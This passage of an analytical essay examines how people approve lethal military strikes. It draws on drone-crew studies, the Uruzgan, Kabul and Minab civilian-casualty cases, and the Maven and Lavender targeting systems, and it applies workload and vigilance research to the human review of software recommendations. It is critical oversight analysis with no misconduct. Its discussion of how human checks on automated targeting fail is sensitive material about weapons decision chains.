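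Neither study had a comparison group, which is the most important gap. Campo says that the Air Force has no standard for how much emotion killing should produce, so he can't tell whether a 32% rate of negative responses is too high or too low, though a rate of zero would have alarmed him. His interviews are good evidence against the claim that remote crews feel nothing, but they can't rule out that crews feel less than they would in person. The ladybug experiments give some reason to think that crews do feel less.

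### Resolution and viewing time

Blair and House found that many drone crews connected more deeply with the experience of killing, contrary to the popular belief that distance shields them. Blair flew gunships over Iraq before he moved to Predators, and House counselled Predator and Reaper crews. They propose that the distance that counts is cognitive, and that it depends on resolution (how clearly the crew can see the target) and dwell time (how long the crew watches). Resolution makes the target recognisable as a person, and dwell time lets that knowledge sink in.

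One example comes from Joseph Chapa, an Air Force officer who studies ethics. A pilot who was himself a parent waited for hours until a wanted man had walked far enough from his child, then killed him without hurting the child. The child went back and began to arrange the pieces of the father's body into human shape. The pilot asked for another crew to take over. He had grasped part of what was at stake before he fired, or he would not have waited. Seeing the child afterwards must have made the rest much harder to ignore.

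In its simplest form, this theory predicts that crews will react more strongly when the picture is sharper and when they have watched for longer. Campo looked for both effects and found neither. The result for video quality is easy to reconcile with the theory, because the upgrade was from 480 to 720 lines and the older picture was already highly detailed. Once a crew can see that a man is holding his son's hand, a sharper image may add nothing that matters morally.

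The result for tracking time is more of a problem. Blair and House had noticed a similar pattern, in which strikes were less traumatic the better their crews knew certain targets. They explain this by distinguishing two kinds of enemy. A "tragic" enemy fights for understandable reasons, as a conscript does, and killing him gets harder the better the crew knows him. A "malicious" enemy has done terrible things and will do more. Learning about him at first makes killing him harder, because the crew begins to see him as a human being, but after a certain point it gets easier, because the crew knows what he has done. The worst position is in between, when the crew can see a person but doesn't know why he has to die.

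This could explain Campo's result if long tracking made some strikes harder and others easier, so that the effects cancelled out. But all his interviewees denied having formed a personal connection with any target, and none recalled a particular response to killing someone they had tracked for a long time. If the theory were right, at least a few of them should have been in that middle position. Blair and House also base their curve on experience, without measurements, and a curve that can rise or fall with familiarity is compatible with almost any result. To test it, someone would have to record what each crew knew about a target before the strike, then compare the crews' reactions.

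The wording of Campo's question may account for some of the disagreement. He asked crews who had tracked someone for more than a day whether they had developed deep personal knowledge of the target or an intimate connection to him. An airman might well be unwilling to tell an officer that he had grown close to the enemy. He might also truthfully answer no and still know that the man had children. Moral judgment requires only that he recognize the target as a person, not that he feel attached to him. One of Campo's interviewees was glad to have killed someone who was attacking friendly troops, but then began to think that the man had a family and that someone might have forced him to fight.

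Blair and House are mainly concerned with protecting crews from trauma, which can conflict with helping them judge. They recommend telling crews as much as possible about their targets, partly because those who agree with a strike suffer less from it. They want this information to be honest and crews to reach their own conclusions. Disagreement was clearly possible, since Blair once had a shouting match with someone in an operations centre over a target. But a briefing that dwells on a man's crimes will produce agreement more reliably than one that also covers the doubts about his identity and the people who depend on him. If an organisation uses briefings to keep up morale, it can't treat the crew's agreement as independent evidence that the strike is right.

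### What to show the person who approves

Anyone designing an approval process should worry less about where the approver sits than about what they see. In the 2017 experiment, it made no significant difference whether the students believed the machine was nearby or across the country. Crews in Nevada and Lincolnshire reacted strongly to civilian deaths they saw by satellite link. Moving an official closer to the action would probably achieve little if the screen still showed only a reference number and a button. This is an inference, because none of these studies randomly varied what people saw of the consequences, but it fits the evidence better than the view that distance alone dulls the sense of what is at stake.

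Before deciding, the approver should see who will be affected and how badly, in ordinary words. "Two adults and a child are in the house" is better than a code for the level of expected damage. Pictures help if they reveal something relevant, such as the child, but Campo's high-definition result suggests that a sharper picture of the same thing adds little.

The approver should also see and hear what is at stake for everyone involved. Drone crews hear fear in the voices of the soldiers they support, and sometimes gunfire behind them, but they hear nothing from the people under the camera. In Campo's study, danger to friendly troops produced the highest rate of emotional response. A crew may therefore understand one side's stakes far better than the other's. The remedy is to keep the radio on and have someone report on nearby civilians with the same urgency.

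The approver should learn what happened after the strike. A Reaper crew usually does, because the aircraft stays overhead, but an officer who approved the strike from a summary may have moved on to the next request. The organisation can send the results to everyone who approved, including what they got wrong. It should also report what followed a refusal wherever it can. A Reaper crew member told Lee that the strikes that troubled him were the ones called off, for example because civilians were nearby, when he had to leave someone free to kill. An approver who sees only the harm done by approvals will get a one-sided idea of the stakes. Seeing the aftermath can also harm people, so they need rest and support.

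To check whether any of this works, the organisation can occasionally hide the summary just before a decision and ask the approver who will be affected, how badly, and what will happen if they refuse. Someone else then compares the answers with the file. This is a better test than asking approvers whether they feel engaged, because nearly everyone will say they do. An approver who can't say who is in the house has not grasped the stakes, even if their heart is racing. The test would also be fair to the "absolutely cold" crew member, who might answer perfectly.

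## Tracing where in the chain the decision is made

An approver can describe everything in the file correctly and still approve a disastrous action, because the file may be wrong. Having the relevant facts is one of the five conditions for a moral judgment, and whether the approver has them depends mostly on other people.

An investigator can find where a decision was in effect settled by working backwards from the strike. The investigator first asks what fact would have made the approver refuse, and who had that fact or could easily have found it, then follows it towards the approver until it disappears or changes. People further along the chain could still have stopped the strike, but only by questioning a description that everyone before them had accepted.

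In three American strikes that killed civilians, the crucial fact was lost in different ways. These strikes are well documented because they went wrong, so they show how a chain can fail but not how often it does.

### Uruzgan, 2010: children become adolescents

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, an American special forces team was operating with Afghan soldiers in Uruzgan province, in southern Afghanistan. For more than three hours, a Predator crew in Nevada followed three vehicles carrying more than two dozen people on the road some distance from the team. Imagery analysts in Florida, known as screeners, watched the same video and typed what they saw to the crew. The crew then spoke by radio to the team's attack controller, who informed the ground commander, an Army captain. The captain had to decide whether to attack, and he depended on whatever information reached him through these relays.

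The Los Angeles Times obtained the transcript of the crew's conversations and published an account in 2011. When the screeners reported at least one child, the sensor operator doubted that children would be out at that hour. The pilot asked why the screeners hadn't said "possible" child, and complained that they were quicker to report children than rifles. The crew then told the controller about a possible rifle and two possible children. The controller asked whether the children were toddlers or teenagers, and the crew answered that they were more like adolescents, about 12 years old. Later the crew reported that the screeners now saw only one adolescent. The controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

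No one lied at any step in this exchange. The video was ambiguous, and "possible" fairly described what anyone could see. But the crew didn't apply the same doubt to the men, whom they readily took for fighters. Several small changes turned a report that should have made the captain stop into one he could reasonably set aside.

The captain approved the attack, and Army helicopters fired on the vehicles. The Predator crew then saw women and children among the survivors. By the American count, 15 or 16 men died and 12 people were wounded. Village elders counted 23 dead, including two boys aged three and four.

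The US Army investigation, led by Major General Timothy McHale, found that the Predator crew had ignored or played down signs that the convoy was not an attacking force. It also found that the command posts above the captain had failed to give him the analysis that would have shown this. The captain didn't clearly understand who was in the vehicles or where they were going. He thought they were moving to attack his team, but they were about 12 kilometres away from it when the helicopters fired.

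Both the factual check and the rule check failed here, because the captain was applying the rules to a false description of the convoy. The screeners knew the most about the children, but the crew's radio messages largely determined what the captain believed. He might still have saved the passengers by asking for the screeners' own words. But he also had intelligence that the Taliban were gathering nearby, and a conscientious officer with the same information could well have made the same decision.

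### Kabul, 2021: everything fits

On 29 August 2021, during the American evacuation of Kabul, a drone killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and nine members of his family, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport, and US forces expected another attack. They had intelligence that the attackers would use a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in Kabul.

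Ahmadi drove a white Corolla, and that morning he stopped near a building the Americans associated with Islamic State. The strike cell, the team directing the drone, followed him for about eight hours. They saw him collect a bag like one mentioned in the intelligence, and later watched men load heavy containers into his car. The bag held a laptop and the containers held water. When he drove into his own courtyard, the commander approved the strike.

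The Air Force inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, investigated and reported that November that he had found no violation of the law. He attributed the strike to errors in execution combined with breakdowns in communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes. The video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch, though Said thought a viewer would notice the child only by looking for one. CNN reported that the CIA had sent an urgent warning that civilians were probably present, but it arrived seconds before the missile hit.

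Unlike the captain in Uruzgan, the people who made this decision had the pictures and hours to study them. Extra hours of watching help only if the watchers are prepared to change their minds, and in Kabul each new observation made the team more confident. A man who carries a bag and loads containers into a car looks the same whether he is a terrorist or an aid worker, so these observations should have counted for very little. But the team had started by assuming the car was the suspect's and judged everything against that assumption.

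The factual check failed, and the team in effect made the decision early in the day, when it chose which white Corolla to follow. Nobody in the strike cell knew who Ahmadi was. His employer and neighbours did, but nobody investigating him as a suspected bomber contacted them. Said recommended that strike cells adopt procedures to counter confirmation bias, including a "red team", a person or group whose job is to argue against the prevailing view.

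### Minab, 2026: a school in an old record

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The school stood in the same walled compound as a Revolutionary Guard base. According to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, the building had once belonged to the base, but the Iranians had fenced it off and converted it into a school more than a decade earlier.

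An American intelligence analyst noticed the change in 2019, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The analyst recorded it in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, although Congress's auditors reported long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

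The analyst's knowledge was public and easy to find. The school had a website and had been online for years, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. Human Rights Watch (2026) reviewed about 40 publicly available satellite images of the area from the past 25 years. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, as Albergotti (2026) mentions in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

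The US has not named the person who approved the strike. Albergotti's military sources described how such a target would normally reach that person. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, keeps a list of targets that the US has compiled over decades. Military lawyers examine the list, and reviewers look at the targets again in the last day or two before a strike. Anyone in this process who had identified the building as a school would have taken it off the list. The rule check could therefore have saved the school, but the people applying it had a record that described the building as a military facility. A US official confirmed to Associated Press that the people developing targets did not know it was a school.

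Other safeguards could have caught the mistake. American doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, in which staff check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. One former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip this step on the first day of a campaign, but it isn't clear whether Central Command did the vetting. The Pentagon also keeps "no-strike lists" of protected sites such as schools and hospitals. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon office updating the lists, told the Associated Press that staff knew they were out of date and that cuts to the office had stopped the updates.

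The cuts also reached Central Command, whose team for reducing civilian harm shrank from ten people to one, according to Zhang (2026) in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, adds that the Pentagon scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work. Nobody can be sure that a larger staff would have found the school, but checking whether a supposed barracks had become a school was the kind of work they were there to do.

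The reported death toll varies by source and date. Iranian state media reported 168. In April the local prosecutor reduced the total to 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. Airwars (2026), a London group that records civilian casualties, has since identified 157 people by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Its estimate ranges from 157 to 168. A UN fact-finding mission also reported 157 dead, including 123 children. The remaining disagreement is small given how few of the bodies were intact, and the best current figure is at least 157.

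The United States has still not published its official findings on Minab. After the Kabul strike, the Defense Department accepted responsibility and published details in less than a month. According to the Associated Press, most of the investigative work on Minab was complete by July, but Central Command was still reviewing it. In October, Bloomberg reported that officials planned to hold back the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released it. The account of the analyst's note therefore depends on journalists and their mostly anonymous sources.

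### Did people or software make the error at Minab?

Albergotti's sources blamed people for the mistake. They argued that the US had selected the compound long in advance, while the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. They also thought AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since software could have compared old and new satellite images or searched the web.

EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises what people involved in the internal review told Bloomberg for a later investigation. They said military records still labelled the school as a Guard facility, and Maven, the American targeting software, then recommended it as one of the sites to attack on the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted these recommendations too much, and specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site. Bloomberg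 did not report that the software ordered the attack, and David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said he believed a person made the final decision.

These accounts are compatible. People let the record go out of date, and the software appears to have turned it into a recommendation. The stale record looks like the more basic cause. If it had been correct, the site would presumably not have been on the list for Maven to recommend. Without Maven, planners might still have chosen the compound from the same list, as they would have in earlier wars. But a recommendation can make old information look newly checked, and an officer who sees a site near the top of today's list may not realise that nobody has looked at it properly since 2019.

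Whether AI would have avoided the error depends on which sources people had it check. A program that searched current maps might well have found the school, but one that read the official database would have repeated what it contained, only faster. The Los Angeles Times reports that some targeting experts want software to compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and send any discrepancy to a person.

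Petraeus is probably right that a human made the final decision. But that person could have been alert, humane and free to refuse, and still had no reason to refuse an attack on a Revolutionary Guard naval facility. Explaining why the children died therefore requires examining the database.

### Somalia before and after Maven

A single strike can't show whether targeting software makes civilian deaths more or less common. In November 2026 Airwars published *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an attempt to find out from the early history of Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that led to today's Maven system. Shabibi dates Maven's arrival in Somalia to December 2017, based on reporting by Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about the programme. American special forces had been fighting the insurgent group Al Shabaab there for years, and the programme's engineers had first trained its models on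 thousands of hours of drone video from Somalia.

Airwars, which has records of alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007, compared the numbers of strikes and of civilians reportedly harmed in the two years before Maven arrived with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports the figures below, except for deaths per strike, which were calculated by dividing those figures.

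| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier average per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths come from a higher average per strike. That rise is uncertain because one strike that kills many civilians can shift the average, and with so few strikes, the change from 1 in 7 to about 1 in 5 could be due to chance.

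The larger problem is that other things changed at about the same time. Earlier in 2017 President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Before that, US forces there needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also relied more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased the number of strikes, the harm from each one, or both.

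To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would need to know which strikes used it and compare them with similar strikes carried out without it under the same rules. The Pentagon rarely discloses this. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed, and the study's main conclusion is only that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm. The numbers support that conclusion, but they are also consistent with Maven having prevented some deaths that the looser rules would otherwise have caused.

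A case from Syria shows more directly how software can start a chain of decisions. In October 2019, as American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it. A man named Barakat later told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. The commander decided to attack, but would not have faced that decision if Maven had not detected the vehicle.

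### Many human decisions as a form of control

Defenders of the existing system can reply that this way of tracing a strike sets too high a standard for the last person, because no officer can personally verify every photograph, map and informant. Armed forces divide the work so that analysts, lawyers, targeteers, commanders and crews each check a part of it, and this chain of human decisions controls the use of force. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions for meaningful human control likewise apply to the whole system.

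The chain also stops strikes, but stopped strikes rarely make the news. RAF Reaper crews began the strike process far more often than they fired. Several checks can also be much safer than one. If five reviewers each independently miss half of all errors, only about 3% of errors will get past all five.

That calculation holds only if the reviewers miss errors independently of one another. If all five rely on the same wrong database entry, they will all miss the error, and adding reviewers won't help. Staff reviewed the building in Minab several times. In Kabul, many people watched the same video with the same suspicion. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI that copies existing tasks can speed up such errors.

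A long chain can also leave out moral judgment. The analyst labels a building, the lawyer assumes the label is right, and the commander assumes anything the lawyer has passed is acceptable. Each person does their job properly, but nobody asks whether the building ought to be destroyed. A chain of human decisions amounts to control only if people later in the chain have their own evidence and the power to stop the action, and if someone is responsible for asking the moral question.

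### Remedies upstream

The easiest remedy is to put a date and a source next to every fact that the approval depends on. The label "Revolutionary Guard facility" sounds certain, but adding "according to images from 2019" prompts the approver to ask whether it is still accurate. The date has to be that of the observation, because a date of last review would have made the Minab record look more reliable than it was. Organisations can also set an age at which a fact expires, so that the action can't go ahead until someone has looked again. A reasonable limit depends on how fast the fact can change, since the layout of a runway may stay the same for years while the people inside a house can change in a minute.

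At least one check should use different evidence from the others. For a building, a person or a program might search public maps, local websites and recent images without first seeing the military's label. If the result differs from the official record, no one should act until someone has explained why.

Disagreement should reach the approver in the words of the person who disagreed. In Uruzgan this would have meant sending the screeners' report of children directly to the captain, with the crew's doubts beside it. The crew might have been right to doubt the report, but the captain would have known that they and the screeners disagreed. A person who relays a warning should be able to add a comment but not to replace the warning with a milder one. The same applies to software that summarises reports, since a summary can easily omit a single analyst's dissenting observation.

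If analysts attach every small doubt to every file, approvers will stop reading the doubts. Analysts should prioritize those that would change the decision, such as whether children are present or whether a building is still military. A red team can help find these, provided that it can delay the action and its objections aren't treated as a formality.

The most important remedy is to exercise moral judgment earlier, when people choose the targets and write the rules. The US had seven years between the analyst's note and the strike on Minab, and for most of that time nobody was under pressure to attack anything there. Someone could have checked the site properly in a few hours. Whoever puts a site on a target list should have to explain why destroying it would be justified and what change would make destroying it wrong. They should also have to renew that explanation regularly. The final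 approver can then concentrate on what may have changed since.

Rules deserve even more attention because each one applies to many cases. When the administration dropped the requirement of near certainty in Somalia, it accepted a greater risk to civilians in every later strike, before anyone could foresee all the circumstances. No individual approver could have restored the old standard for all of those strikes. The people who set such a rule should state how much additional harm they expect and why they think it is justified, and they should receive the casualty reports.

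Lewis argues that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards, whether a person or a machine gave it. An organisation can check answers before anything goes wrong by regularly picking a few approved actions at random. For each one, someone who had no part in it traces the fact that mattered most back to the original observation, and records how old it was, how many people had confirmed it from separate evidence, and whether anyone had disagreed. If in most cases the fact came from a single old entry that everyone copied, the organisation could be heading for another Minab, but it still has time to correct the record.

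## Measuring whether there is time and attention to judge

Even a correct file is no use to an approver who has no time to read it or is too tired to take it in. Overload is the more obvious danger, because it forces the approver to rush each request. But an approver with too little to do can also stop paying attention during the hours when nothing happens. Drone crews have had both problems.

### Tired crews

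The RAF's Reaper crews officially worked six days on and three days off, but Lee found that they rarely got that much time off. Many husbands, wives and partners told him that the crew member was tired all the time. Most of them thought crew members could last at most two and a half to three years without a long break. Some lasted five years or more, while others seemed exhausted after two.

Lee suspects repeated surges of adrenaline as well as long hours. Soldiers often feel overwhelmingly sleepy after such surges, and most crew members had one whenever they began the strike process, even if they never fired. A crew could therefore be least alert soon after one strike, just as the next request arrives.

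American crews had similar complaints. In a US Air Force survey published in 2011, nearly half of Predator and Reaper pilots reported high stress, and they blamed long hours, changing shifts and understaffing more than combat. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found in 2014 that the Air Force had fewer pilots per patrol than its own planners considered best, and that heavy workloads cut into training.

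This evidence shows that crews were tired, but not that they judged worse as a result, because nobody compared the decisions of rested and tired crews. Tiredness probably worsened their judgment, given what sleep loss does to people in other jobs, but we don't know by how much.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

During the Second World War, the RAF wanted to know why radar operators missed signals late in their watches. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a clock whose hand moved in small regular steps and occasionally jumped twice as far. Participants watched it for two hours and pressed a key when they saw a double jump. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second, and did slightly worse after that.

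People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even when they aren't tired. In 2005 the vision scientist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues asked people to look for a tool among other objects on a cluttered background. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Later experiments by the same group found that rarity hardly changed people's sensitivity (d′) but made them readier to answer "no", because "no" was nearly always right.

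An approver who receives almost entirely sound proposals is in the same position, except that the habitual answer is "yes". If an organisation plants many of the test cases described earlier in one afternoon, the approver will catch a larger share of the errors than on an ordinary day, and the test will overstate ordinary performance. To measure ordinary performance, the organisation has to plant them sparsely over weeks.

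Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that most of the misses disappeared when people could correct their previous answer, which suggests that they had often seen the target but pressed the usual key too quickly. Wolfe's group responded by testing harder pictures, made to resemble X-rayed luggage, and many of the misses remained even when people could correct their answers. Letting reviewers take back an approval would therefore prevent some errors, but not those they never noticed.

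Boredom alone has less consistent effects. The engineer Missy Cummings had 30 people spend four hours supervising simulated drones that needed little input. The best performer concentrated for most of the session, but the next-best group was distracted for about 30% of it, reading or checking their phones. People can apparently get distracted and still do well if the task regains their attention in time. A request for approval does get the approver's attention, but it can't make them examine what they are approving, and after 200 routine requests they may barely look.

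### How busy is too busy

Utilization is the share of working time that required decisions take up. It equals the number of requests per hour multiplied by the time each one needs. Thirty requests an hour at 90 seconds each take 2,700 of the hour's 3,600 seconds, so utilization is 75%.

*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several earlier studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. In one of those studies, people redirected simulated missiles in flight. None of the studies was about moral judgment, so nobody knows whether 70% is the right limit for someone deciding whether to kill. The figure is best treated as a rough ceiling, and hard decisions probably call for a lower one.

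The mathematics of queues gives an independent reason to take the ceiling seriously. Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, describe a model that treats the operator like a single cashier, with vehicles joining a queue whenever they need help. If requests arrive at random and vary widely in length, the standard formula for the average wait is:

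average wait = time per decision × utilization ÷ (1 − utilization)

For decisions that take 90 seconds on average, it gives these results:

| Requests per hour | Utilization | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 1.5 minutes |
| 28 | 70% | 3.5 minutes |
| 30 | 75% | 4.5 minutes |
| 36 | 90% | 13.5 minutes |

Increasing requests from 30 to 36 an hour triples the wait. Beyond 70%, a small increase in traffic causes long delays, although the curve has no sudden break at that point.

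An approver who can't let the queue grow has to limit the time spent on each request. At 120 requests an hour, keeping the approver busy 70% of the time leaves 21 seconds for each. That may be enough to confirm that a vehicle in an empty field is a tank, but it isn't enough to read about a family in a house next to the target and consider whether to wait until they leave.

Utilization is also easy to misread when approvers rush. An approver who receives 120 requests an hour and should spend 90 seconds on each has three hours of work for every hour available, a utilization of 300%. If they spend only 20 seconds on each, they will appear busy 67% of the time in an activity log, which looks healthy. An auditor should therefore calculate utilization from the time a proper review needs rather than the time approvers take. The organisation can measure the time needed by timing experienced reviewers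 on a sample of cases, with no queue or deadline.

### How many machines one person can supervise

The same reasoning applies to vehicles. "Fan-out" is the number of vehicles that one person can supervise. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a vehicle can manage alone before its performance becomes unacceptable, and on interaction time, which is how long the operator needs to put it right:

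fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If each drone can fly for ten minutes between interventions and an intervention takes 90 seconds, the operator can help one drone and then has 600 seconds for the others. The fan-out is therefore 600 ÷ 90 + 1, or about 7.7, so one person could supervise seven drones.

This assumes that the operator attends to every drone the moment it needs help. In practice drones wait, either because the operator is busy with another or because the operator hasn't noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell add this waiting time to the formula:

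fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each drone waits two minutes on average, the result is 600 ÷ 210 + 1, or about 3.9, so the limit falls from seven drones to three.

To estimate the waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most with military or flying experience, each supervise four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Each person used one of four versions of the software. Including waiting time reduced the estimated fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the version. Waits caused by problems the operator hadn't noticed made up 63% of all waiting time in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones.

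One version predicted periods of heavy workload and recommended schedule changes to relieve them, but its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they neglected the drones. In the most automated version, the software armed and fired unless the operator objected within 30 seconds, which put the person on the loop. This removed a lot of work, but operators still failed to notice problems, which led to this version's 36% reduction. Only three people used each version, so these percentages are rough, but the experiment does show that advice can take up attention as well as save it.

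In other simulations, one person has controlled between one and 12 drones. Researchers at Coventry University concluded that one remote supervisor could efficiently handle five self-driving vehicles without being overwhelmed. Limits vary so much with the task that a number from one system is not a reliable guide to another. Fan-out also measures only whether the vehicles keep working, so an operator could keep seven drones usefully occupied without ever having time to consider whether one of them should fire.

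### What Maven's figures imply

The best-known claim about Maven is that it let about 20 people match the 2003 targeting cell, which had more than 2,000 people and is widely considered the most efficient in American history. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) dates the achievement to 2022. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) traces how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system through exercises in which soldiers found, chose and fired at practice targets. By early 2026, every US combatant command had licences for the software.

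If the two cells did the same work, the smaller one spent about a hundredth of the human labour on each target. Much of the labour that disappeared was drudgery, such as copying coordinates from one screen to another, which involves no moral judgment. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, quotes the Pentagon's chief AI officer as saying that commanders had previously needed eight or nine separate systems. But the comparison measures only staff and output, and an exercise against practice targets can't show how many civilians the smaller team would have harmed in a real war.

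Army leaders hope to go further. Probasco reports that they envision firing units making 1,000 high-quality decisions in an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people shared these equally and each decision needed only one of them, each person would make 50 an hour, with about 50 seconds for each at 70% utilization. If a single commander had to approve all 1,000, he or she would have about two and a half seconds for each at the same utilization. The Army presumably means to spread the decisions over many units, but the figure is meaningless as a measure of quality without the number of people deciding.

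### The pace in Iran

The 2026 war with Iran was the first large test of Maven at this speed. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* puts the total above 5,500 by 11 March, the twelfth day, and CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) puts it above 13,000 by 6 April. The pace therefore slowed, averaging about 460 targets a day up to 11 March and about 290 a day after that.

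A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but that rate doesn't show how long anyone took to approve each strike. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the first strikes as the result of months and in some cases years of planning against those targets, according to the U.S. Department of War. Officers could have approved most of the first day's list long before the war and without hurry, although the school at Minab shows that people may not check a target even when they have years to do so.

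Later targets are more worrying because many of them were probably new. Klare reports that Maven can go through damage reports after an attack and produce a new target list within minutes. Software then determines how many requests arrive, while the number of approvers stays the same.

Yet a careful final review would have needed few people. At the campaign's average of about 340 targets a day, spending ten minutes on each would take 57 hours. If approvers spent 70% of their time reviewing, that would require about 81 staff hours, or 11 people working eight-hour shifts. Even the first day's 1,000 targets would have needed only about 30 people. The United States had about 50,000 service members deployed in and around the region. This estimate is crude, because targets arrive in bursts and approvers need enough rank and training, but it suggests that any shortage of time for the final decision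 would have resulted from choices about staffing and delay. Finding and checking the facts beforehand takes far more labour.

### Twenty seconds with Lavender

The best-known claim about hurried approval concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that helped identify suspected militants in Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call, citing interviews with six intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspects. Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. One officer described handling dozens of targets a day and adding nothing beyond a stamp of approval.

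The Israeli military denied this. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think the report of seconds-long approvals was probably wrong. They cite later reporting by the Washington Post and argue that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had decided to accept.

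According to +972, the army checked a sample of several hundred names from Lavender's lists by hand, found about 90% of them correct, and then let officers rely on the lists. If so, commanders made the important judgment when they decided to accept roughly one wrong name in ten, and a junior officer would then have had little reason to investigate each name.

Utilization supports the same conclusion. Sixty approvals a day at 20 seconds each take only 20 minutes. Unless those officers had a lot of other work, they could have spent five minutes on each name and finished in five hours. If the report is accurate, the volume of requests alone doesn't explain the haste, and hiring more reviewers might not make each review any longer.

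What the reviewer checks also matters more than how long the review takes. Checking that a target is male would catch a woman whom the system had confused with a militant, but not a man who had a similar name or had inherited a militant's phone. The reviewer would have almost no ability to detect those errors, whether the check took 20 seconds or 20 minutes.

Timestamped records of which files each officer opened, and for how long, could settle what happened. Israel has not published any, so the dispute rests on accounts from anonymous officers on one side and general descriptions of procedure on the other.

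### Does automation free time for judgment?

Military officers reasonably reply that if software does the sorting, people should have more time for the decisions that matter. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the Iran campaign, said that AI tools could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days, so that leaders could "cut through the noise". Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026), by an American lieutenant colonel, Matthew Fecteau, adds that analysts still verify the intelligence, lawyers still review it and commanders still decide.

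Whether software gives an officer more time to judge depends on what happens to the time it saves. An officer who handles six requests an hour might spend eight minutes on each gathering information and two minutes deciding. If software cuts the gathering to one minute, the officer has nine minutes to think about each request, as long as there are still six an hour. With the same software, that falls to two minutes at 20 requests an hour and one minute at 30.

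The argument also depends on the assumption that gathering information and judging are separate activities. Slow computers wasted some of those eight minutes, but during the rest the officer was learning about the case, and might have come across a detail that nobody had thought to include in a summary. Spending all nine minutes on a summary may therefore prepare the officer to judge less well than spending them on the sources.

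Fecteau shares part of this worry, but he thinks the greater danger is that people will agree with the model instead of challenging it. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told members of Congress in September that the person making the final decision often lacks the time, information or ability to challenge a recommendation (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

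To find out who is right, the Pentagon could compare the same kinds of decision before and after Maven. It would need the number of requests each approver received per hour, how long they spent on each, which original sources they opened and how many planted errors they caught. It should report grave decisions separately, because they can be lost in an average. The officers are right if approvers now spend longer on strikes near houses and catch more errors, and their critics are right if only the number of strikes has gone up.

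### Giving approvers enough time

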